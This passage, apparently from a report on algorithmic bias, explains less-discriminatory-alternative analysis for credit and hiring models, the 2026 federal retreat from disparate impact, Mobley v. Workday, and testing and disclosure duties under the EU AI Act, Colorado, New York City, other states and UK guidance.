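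The claim that a better alternative "almost always exists" also has limits. It follows from the optimal-model argument that a lender already making the best possible use of its data can't narrow the selection rate gap without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues accept that there is less room for improvement when a model makes few errors. Gathering new information, such as rent payments, may then help more than retraining the model.

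### Why a better test score doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a rejected applicant sues the lender, obtains its records and produces a rival model that is more accurate and has less disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that this proves almost nothing by itself. As long as no two applicants are identical, a program can recognise each person and approve both the good payers in the lender's old training records and everyone who applied after the lender's model went into use. This program is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless because it has only memorised people it has already seen.

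No court would accept such a blatant trick. But flexible models, such as large neural networks, also memorise their training data to varying degrees, and there is no sharp line between the trick and ordinary learning. Developers guard against memorisation by testing a model on data they have set aside. By the time a case reaches court, the claimant may have seen all the available data, leaving none for such a test.

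Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected, on future applicants, to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. If the two models are of the same type, comparing them on representative data is usually enough. If the lender used a simple formula and the claimant offers a huge neural network, the court has to judge whether the network's advantage would hold for future applicants.

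Two models may look identical during development, but a year of use may reveal that the rejected one would have produced a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think it fairer to judge a company's past conduct on the data it had at the time. The later data are more useful for deciding which model it should use from now on. A court might therefore order a lender to change its model without concluding that the original choice was wrong.

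### How hard is the search?

A defendant might reply that different base rates make a gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They measure a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where λ sets how much a wrongly approved applicant matters. If group A has the higher base rate, a rival with equal selection rates and no loss of utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

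U* = 1 − min(n_A / n₊, λ × n_B / n₋) × (p_A − p_B).

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good payers and defaulters, and p_A and p_B are the base rates. In the lending example these are 1,000 and 1,000, 800 and 1,200, and 50% and 30%. Setting λ to 1.5 makes utility rank the models by accuracy, and gives

U* = 1 − min(1.25, 1.25) × 0.2 = 0.75.

A utility of 0.75 corresponds to 90% accuracy. The lender's model is 84% accurate and has a utility of only 0.6, so a more equal and equally accurate set of decisions exists. However, finding it might require knowing in advance who will repay. The result shows that arithmetic alone doesn't rule out an alternative, but it doesn't give the lender a model it could use.

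A company might also say that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether an alternative exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof relates this problem to the classic puzzle of whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. In the lender's case, approving each type of applicant changes the gap and the utility by a certain amount, and the puzzle is to find the right combination of types to approve.

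Finding the very best model is NP-hard, but a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best as it likes. If the law ignores trivial improvements, as it sensibly would, NP-hardness is a poor excuse for not searching.

Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, either on random resamples of the same data or with different random seeds. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest selection rate gap on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. The table compares the picked versions with the average of the 100 versions, using census data about income.

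| Model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility (× 100) | How often the pick really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (could be chance) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

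For random forests, the search narrowed the gap slightly and utility rose, but for logistic regression utility fell. On a second dataset, of German credit records, none of the changes was statistically significant. The search found the best of the 100 versions about 1% of the time, no better than picking at random. This dataset is small, and its gap was tiny to begin with.

The gains are modest, but the search was crude, took few resources, and used group membership only to compare finished models. A company that had not searched would find it hard to argue that even a search this basic was too burdensome.

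The last column is relevant to a disagreement about whether a rejected model should count as evidence against a company. Black and colleagues suggest that it could, because it might show that the company knew of a better option and refused it. Laufer and colleagues point out that a company searching in good faith often passes over the model that later turns out best. If courts punish companies for every such model in their files, companies will be safest if they keep no files. It would be better for courts to ask what the company's tests showed when it made the choice.

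### When the remedy uses race or sex

Setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group usually achieves the four-fifths ratio with the least loss of accuracy. In the lending example, moving 56 approvals from group A to group B would raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. If repayment chances change steadily around the old threshold, only about 12 fewer of the 2,000 decisions would be correct.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which codified disparate impact, also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lender that refuses one applicant and approves another with the same score because of race is engaging in ordinary disparate treatment.

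Discarding a test's results can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the people who had earned promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

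Choosing between models during development looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. Black and colleagues use a similar distinction to answer an objection based on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions. That ruling concerned the use of race in decisions about individual applicants. A developer who compares two models' selection rates makes no decision about any individual, and the chosen model need not use anyone's race as an input. They add that the constitutional clause behind the ruling doesn't directly bind private companies.

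Reweighing, constrained training and adversarial training are harder to classify, because they use group membership only or mainly in training. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Replacing a bad label carries much less risk. For example, a hospital that selects patients for a programme by illness instead of spending has a medical reason for the change, whatever its effect on racial gaps.

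### The Justice Department's opinion

The federal government has turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which ordered agencies to give its enforcement a lower priority. In the order, he objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The Justice Department quoted those words on 9 June 2026 when it announced a more far-reaching step.

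That step was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the department that advises the executive branch on law. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, arguing from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for unequal results has an incentive to adjust those results by race, as New Haven did. Under the opinion's reasoning, the government may not push employers into discrimination that it could not lawfully carry out itself.

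To keep Title VII within the Constitution, the office reads disparate impact as a way of exposing practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. It sets three limits:

- **Justification.** An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively related to the job.
- **Cause.** The claimant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
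- **Alternative.** The claimant must prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and be equally effective, taking its cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment stands.

On this reading, an employer could probably defend a CV-screening model by showing that it was useful, even if the employer had not searched for alternatives. The company would win a dispute like Upstart's, because the two sides reasonably disagreed about accuracy. The office also objects to the paperwork that the Uniform Guidelines require when an employer validates a test, which includes 19 to 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study.

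Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would let businesses hire on performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate impact law applies the right standard for performance, which is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. An employer doesn't sacrifice performance by dropping a test that fails to measure this. Burrows also argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons the employer can't explain, and that the doctrine protects qualified workers of every background.

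The government's worry about incentives is justified, since the easiest way for the lender to reach 0.8 is to set a different threshold for each group. Its reading of the statute is less convincing. In *Griggs*, the Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not just the motives. The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. It also cites cases in which "necessary" meant no more than useful or convenient. But Congress asked employers to show "business necessity", and if any rational purpose is enough, the phrase adds very little.

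The opinion may also expose an employer to accusations of discrimination whether or not it switches to an equally effective model with a smaller racial effect. Refusing to switch can suggest that the original practice was a pretext for discrimination. Yet the office also states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could include switching models to reduce a racial gap. The safest course may be to document a business reason for the new model, such as better prediction, but that reason isn't available when the two models are equally accurate.

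### What the agencies have withdrawn

Several changes followed within months, though some of them are still only proposals:

- At the end of June, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). This makes remedies based on group membership riskier still.
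- In July, the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule. It will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- On 31 July, the government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use selection procedures related to the job.
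- In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC said that its withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers can keep using the four-fifths calculation, which is a ratio of selection rates, whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn.

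Data may also become scarcer. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC every year. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate, while Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democrat, said that ending them would cripple the commission's ability to protect workers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't show whether a hiring model has a disparate impact. But the EEOC has used them to decide where to investigate, a function that private claimants will find hard to replace.

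### What claimants, states and lenders are left with

Title VII remains in force. The DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private claimants can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, and state-law claims also remain available. An employer that stopped testing its models because of the opinion could still lose in court. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

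Claimants are still likely to face stronger opposition. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that the department's arguments will appear in future challenges to the disparate impact doctrine. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. The department's opinion expressly does not address age discrimination. Courts don't apply the same constitutional scrutiny to age as to race, so much of the department's argument doesn't apply to disparate impact claims by older applicants.

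States can enforce their own civil-rights laws, and some have gone further than the federal government. New Jersey issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, which Laufer and colleagues list among the official statements that companies should search for less discriminatory alternatives. Newer state and city AI laws separately require testing and disclosure.

The June opinion doesn't cover credit, which falls under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Until 2024, federal regulators expected lenders to avoid unjustified disparate impact. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified alternative policies that would have cost the companies some interest revenue, which suggests that it didn't require alternatives to be free. In November 2025, under new leadership, the bureau proposed removing disparate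 impact claims from its main fair-lending rule, Regulation B. Lenders therefore can't rely on accounts of the law from 2024 and need to check the rule's current text. Disparate treatment in lending remains unlawful whichever version of the rule applies.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on AI hiring is against a software vendor rather than an employer. Workday sells software for handling job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*.

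Federal employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday would not have been his employer. His lawyers argued that it acted as the employers' agent, because they had given it part of the job of deciding whom to reject. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on that theory. Without it, an employer could pass its screening to a vendor and leave rejected applicants with nobody to hold responsible for the software's design. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

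Vendor liability also affects the search for less discriminatory models. A vendor can compare a hundred versions of a screening tool, but an employer that rents the tool usually can't. The vendor may also hold data from many employers, which makes small disparities easier to detect. If only employers were liable, vendors would have less legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model, even though they are better placed to find one.

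In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The lawsuit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil-rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" and said the company's logic would expose it to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

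No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. A court's refusal to dismiss a claim means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. A hundred rejections don't establish a disparate impact, because many people outside the protected groups also apply for a hundred jobs without success. Mobley's side will need selection rates by group and evidence that the software, rather than the employers' own requirements or decisions, caused the differences. If Workday then justifies its tools, the case may depend on whether an equally effective model would have rejected fewer of the people who are suing.

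## Duties to test, document and disclose, and developers' own commitments

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminates. Many researchers and civil-rights groups think such lawsuits come too late and too rarely to keep biased systems out of use. They want laws that require companies to test their systems, keep records and inform people before anyone loses a job or a benefit.

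### Why advocates don't want to rely on lawsuits

Rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them, and they can't see how it scored anyone else. A disparity shows up only across hundreds or thousands of applicants, and the employer or vendor holds those records. Mobley could suspect a pattern after applying for more than 100 jobs, but someone who loses a single job because of a biased score has nothing to compare it with.

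This changes what it pays a company to do. Suppose a biased screening tool would do £1 million of harm to applicants, and £50,000 of testing would prevent it. If applicants have a 2% chance of detecting the bias and winning full compensation, then

expected cost of not testing = 2% × £1,000,000 = £20,000.

The company saves £30,000 by not testing. Testing saves it money only if the chance of a successful claim is above 5%. A legal duty to test is meant to change this calculation, but it does so only if someone is likely to enforce it.

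Customers don't put much pressure on vendors either. An employer can compare the price and speed of two screening tools but usually can't tell which is fairer. A vendor that has paid for better labels and larger samples has to charge more for an advantage its customers can't see, so it may lose sales to a vendor that paid for neither.

The provider and the deployer each have some of the information needed to find and explain a disparity. The provider knows what data it used and what the model learned to predict, while the deployer knows who applied, where it set the threshold and what happened to the people it selected. A provider that sells a credit score can't calculate the gap in selection rates between groups without knowing whether the lender approves people above 0.5 or above 0.8. A lender that finds a gap can't trace it to a bad training label without the provider's help. Most of the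 new laws therefore require providers to give deployers documentation.

Opponents reply that discrimination law already covers software, that companies lose customers after a scandal, and that duties imposed in advance burden every system, including harmless ones. The last argument is strong for low-stakes software, which is why most of these laws cover only consequential decisions. It is weaker for hiring or credit, where a few days of testing is a small burden compared with the number of people a system will score.

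### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes the broadest duties. It classes a system as high-risk if it is used in one of several listed areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

A provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also record its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An honest record of these assumptions would have exposed the fault in Optum's hospital software, whose data measured spending.

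The provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions and, where appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. In the experiments on human review, people often followed biased advice without realising it, but the Act does not require anyone to test whether reviewers improve the decisions.

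Deployers must assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system in use. Public bodies, and lenders that use credit scores, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, but ordinary private employers don't have to. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't specify which gap between groups to measure or how large a gap is too large. Leaving this open is defensible, since the right measure depends on the use and the measures conflict. But providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems carry out the required assessment without an outside body. A provider can therefore choose a measure on which its product does well, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that the choice was unreasonable.

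### The delay

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

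That reason is fair, because a provider told to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy will either spend too much or do too little without a standard to aim at. But the delay also has a drawback. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor with a biased CV screener on the market in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged. In practice, many vendors retrain their models often, and regulators will have to decide which updates count as a significant change.

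The amending regulation also weakened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation is more specific than the original Act about cooperation between companies. When a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help it comply. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that help now includes documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The regulation keeps the 2024 Act's exemption for an original provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the second company could be left without the original provider's information in the case where it most needs help.

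### Using sensitive data to find bias

Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which European data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. The ban covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can test for a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It applies only where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

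1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
2. It limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
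6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the exception's aim but wanted the law to keep the test of strict necessity, which the European Commission's draft had loosened. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to biases with sufficiently serious effects. The final text restores the strict necessity test and limits the wider exception to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This addresses much of their concern, though almost any bias in a consequential decision could qualify.

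The safeguards make some useful tests harder. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to write tests for the organisation's own staff to run, as the journalists who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model did. Deleting the data after a correction also makes it harder to check whether the correction lasts. Amsterdam's did not, and a city that had deleted its nationality records after the reweighting would have had to collect them again to discover this.

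Article 4a also creates no duty to look for bias, so a deployer that does not want to know whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group can choose not to use the permission.

### Colorado's first law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. A company that followed the law's steps on documentation, risk management and impact assessments would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

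Business groups called Colorado's AI Act too complicated, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. The legislature postponed it to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued to stop it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", so forcing a company to change its training data or prompts would violate its freedom of speech, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. It also argued that the law did not adequately define key terms such as "algorithmic discrimination", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*.

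The U.S. Department of Justice joined xAI's lawsuit two weeks later. Its *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* objected that the state was making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises the first part of the argument as a claim that the law "compels discrimination". The department later made the same argument against disparate impact in employment.

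The complaint about vagueness is partly right, because measures of fairness conflict and a developer told to take reasonable care could not know which disparity a court would examine. But courts have long applied a standard of reasonable care to doctors and manufacturers, and the law based its definition of discrimination on what other statutes already prohibit. The free-speech claim looks weaker for a tool that scores loan applications than for a chatbot, since a credit score is part of a transaction that the state has long regulated.

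### What Colorado lost and kept

Colorado's legislature settled much of the argument by repealing the law before it took effect. Governor Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services when a system's output plays more than a trivial role and affects the outcome.

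| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Deployers | Removed |
| Reports to the attorney general | Yes | Removed |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Yes | Kept, in a shorter form |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
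| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept, but not for predictions or scores |
| Human review on request | Yes, where technically feasible | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Right to sue under the law itself | No | No |

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, lists the duties removed from the law and regrets losing what it calls important safety and testing requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, written for businesses, calls the same duties burdensome. Both agree that the new law doesn't require anyone to find out whether a system treats groups differently.

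The documents don't fill that gap. Developers must disclose intended uses, types of training data and *known* limitations and risks, so a developer that has never compared error rates by race has no disparity to disclose. Colorado's separate privacy law slightly encourages testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its rules require companies that profile people for such decisions to state whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

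The new rights help individuals more than groups. A person whose file shows the wrong income can have it corrected and have a human review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This definition of human review is more demanding than most, but someone reviewing one file can't see whether the system rejects twice as many people from one group as from another. Hospitals and other health organisations are largely exempt, so the law would impose few duties on a Colorado hospital using software like Optum's.

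The rules on liability may do more to reduce bias than the notices. When someone sues for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws, a court must now divide fault between developer and deployer. A developer can be liable if the customer used the product as intended, and any contract clause that makes the customer pay for the developer's own discrimination is void. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that legislators argued during the drafting over which of the two should be held responsible for a biased result. The liability rules give developers a financial reason to test for bias, provided that claimants can still discover it.

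Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work, assuming the department would need two-fifths of an extra employee.

### Colorado's law on the eve of taking effect

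Even that modest effort may not start on time. In April a federal court granted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement of the 2024 law and any replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in October. The 2024 law remains a target even after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal published in July singled out the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

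The attorney general must also finish the detailed rules by 1 January, and neither side liked the October draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies will see the final rules only shortly before the rules apply. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least 12 months' notice or a formal grace period, and a published estimate of the costs. EPIC told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility.

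The Chamber's request for a cost estimate is reasonable, because without one legislators can't tell whether posting a notice on a website would take a small landlord an hour or a month. But the expensive duties (risk programmes and impact assessments) have already been dropped, which weakens the case for another year's delay.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

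The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, as under the four-fifths rule. The auditor calculates this impact ratio, to use the law's term, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 50 white men, 60 Black men, 60 white women and 40 Black women. It selects 55% of men and 50% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.91. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.91. Both ratios look fine, but the ratio for Black women is 40/60 = 0.67, which an audit of sex and race separately would miss.

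If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap. If 1,000 applicants are split evenly between two groups, and 250 from each group score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them come from one group and 10 from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25.

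The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure, though publishing it would make a disparate impact claim more likely. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't examine whether the tool predicts how well people do the job.

The law defines a tool narrowly. It covers software only if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which under the city's rules means that the output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion drawn from other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets this definition, so an employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can conclude that it needs no audit.

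Many seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside a company can tell whether it uses a covered tool, so the researchers did not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. They called this situation null compliance.

The New York state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 review. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls were misdirected. The department relied on complaints, but candidates rarely know they have grounds to complain.

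An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives potential claimants the evidence they lack, while one that publishes nothing risks little, partly because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation. Requiring companies to file the audit with a regulator, however they judge the tool's role, would remove much of the temptation not to publish.

### Other American states

Other rules in force by December 2026 differ mainly in whether they concern a system's effects or a company's intentions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees or applicants, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Texas's AI law took effect the same day, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A CV screener that rejected far more Black applicants without anyone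 intending it could break the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers a reason to test automated systems for bias, though they don't require it. When someone brings a discrimination claim over such a system, the quality and results of any anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Connecticut's new AI law took effect in October 2026, and one of the first duties it places on employers is to disclose whether layoffs involved AI, which is a separate issue from bias.

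On 1 January 2027 California will add privacy rules on automated decisions, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and to systems that substantially replace human decision-making. They don't apply if the person making the decision understands the output, weighs it with other information and can change the result. Colorado's law covers even systems that only assist a decision. A system would therefore fall outside California's rules if its users met this test on paper, even if they followed its biased recommendations while believing they were exercising judgment.

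California is stricter in another way. Where its rules do apply, a business must let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business is exempt from this requirement if it uses the system only to assess people's ability for hiring or admission, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that wants this exemption will need some evidence that it meets both conditions, which comes closer to requiring a bias test than anything left in Colorado's law.

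### The UK's advice on language models

The UK has not passed a comparable law. The UK Government's *LLM Bias*, part of the *AI Insights* guidance, gives detailed but non-binding advice. It sorts uses of language models into four levels of risk and lists what to do at each.

A developer first answers questions about the application to set its starting risk level, which is high for a tool that influences hiring, loans or medical triage and low for an internal coding assistant. The level then rises by one step for certain subjects, including age and socioeconomic status, because models have shown more bias on them.

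| Level | Examples of what to do about bias | Examples of how to test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic instructions in the prompt | A check before release |
| Medium | Worked examples in the prompt; filters on the output | BBQ questions; automated tests every month |
| High | Further training on under-represented groups; a human in the loop | Tests specific to the field and to combinations of groups; constant monitoring |
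| Critical | Mandatory human approval; a route of appeal; a full audit trail | A monthly external audit; automatic return to an earlier version if results worsen |

Almost every CV shows roughly how old someone is, so on a literal reading a CV screener would automatically be rated critical and need an outside audit every month. That is far more frequent than New York City's yearly audit, and few employers are likely to do it voluntarily.

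The guidance is good on process. It recommends that developers block a release that exceeds the agreed level of bias, even if the model has improved in other respects, and that they record who approved each compromise. It leaves the organisation to decide what level of bias to accept. Some of its technical advice is more optimistic than the evidence supports. It rates instructions in the prompt as a moderately effective remedy with little risk to usefulness, but tests by Xu and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks showed that such instructions can reduce accuracy or fail in realistic prompts. It also suggests making a model explain its reasoning so that people can spot stereotypes, but this fails when the bias doesn't appear in the written explanation.

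### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. In two of these, the companies promised to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and to discuss effects on fairness in their public reports on new models. The commitments set no targets or penalties and did not define a level of bias at which a company should hold a model back.

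The companies did some of what they promised. In December 2023 Anthropic published a study of how its Claude 2 model decided 70 hypothetical cases, such as whether to approve a loan, when only the person's age, race or sex changed. It released the test questions, which other researchers still use under the name DiscrimEval. Anthropic stated in the same paper that it neither endorsed nor permitted using its models to automate these decisions. A later review of 16 companies that had signed the commitments scored them on what they had disclosed publicly, and they averaged only a little over half the available marks. The review covered all the commitments, most of which concern security and other risks, so its scores are weak evidence about bias in particular.

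Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 goes further. It requires teams whose systems allocate resources or opportunities in essential areas to minimise disparities in outcomes between groups. This is one of the few commitments by a large developer that covers results and not just research or reporting. Outsiders can't check whether Microsoft meets it without each product's results broken down by group.

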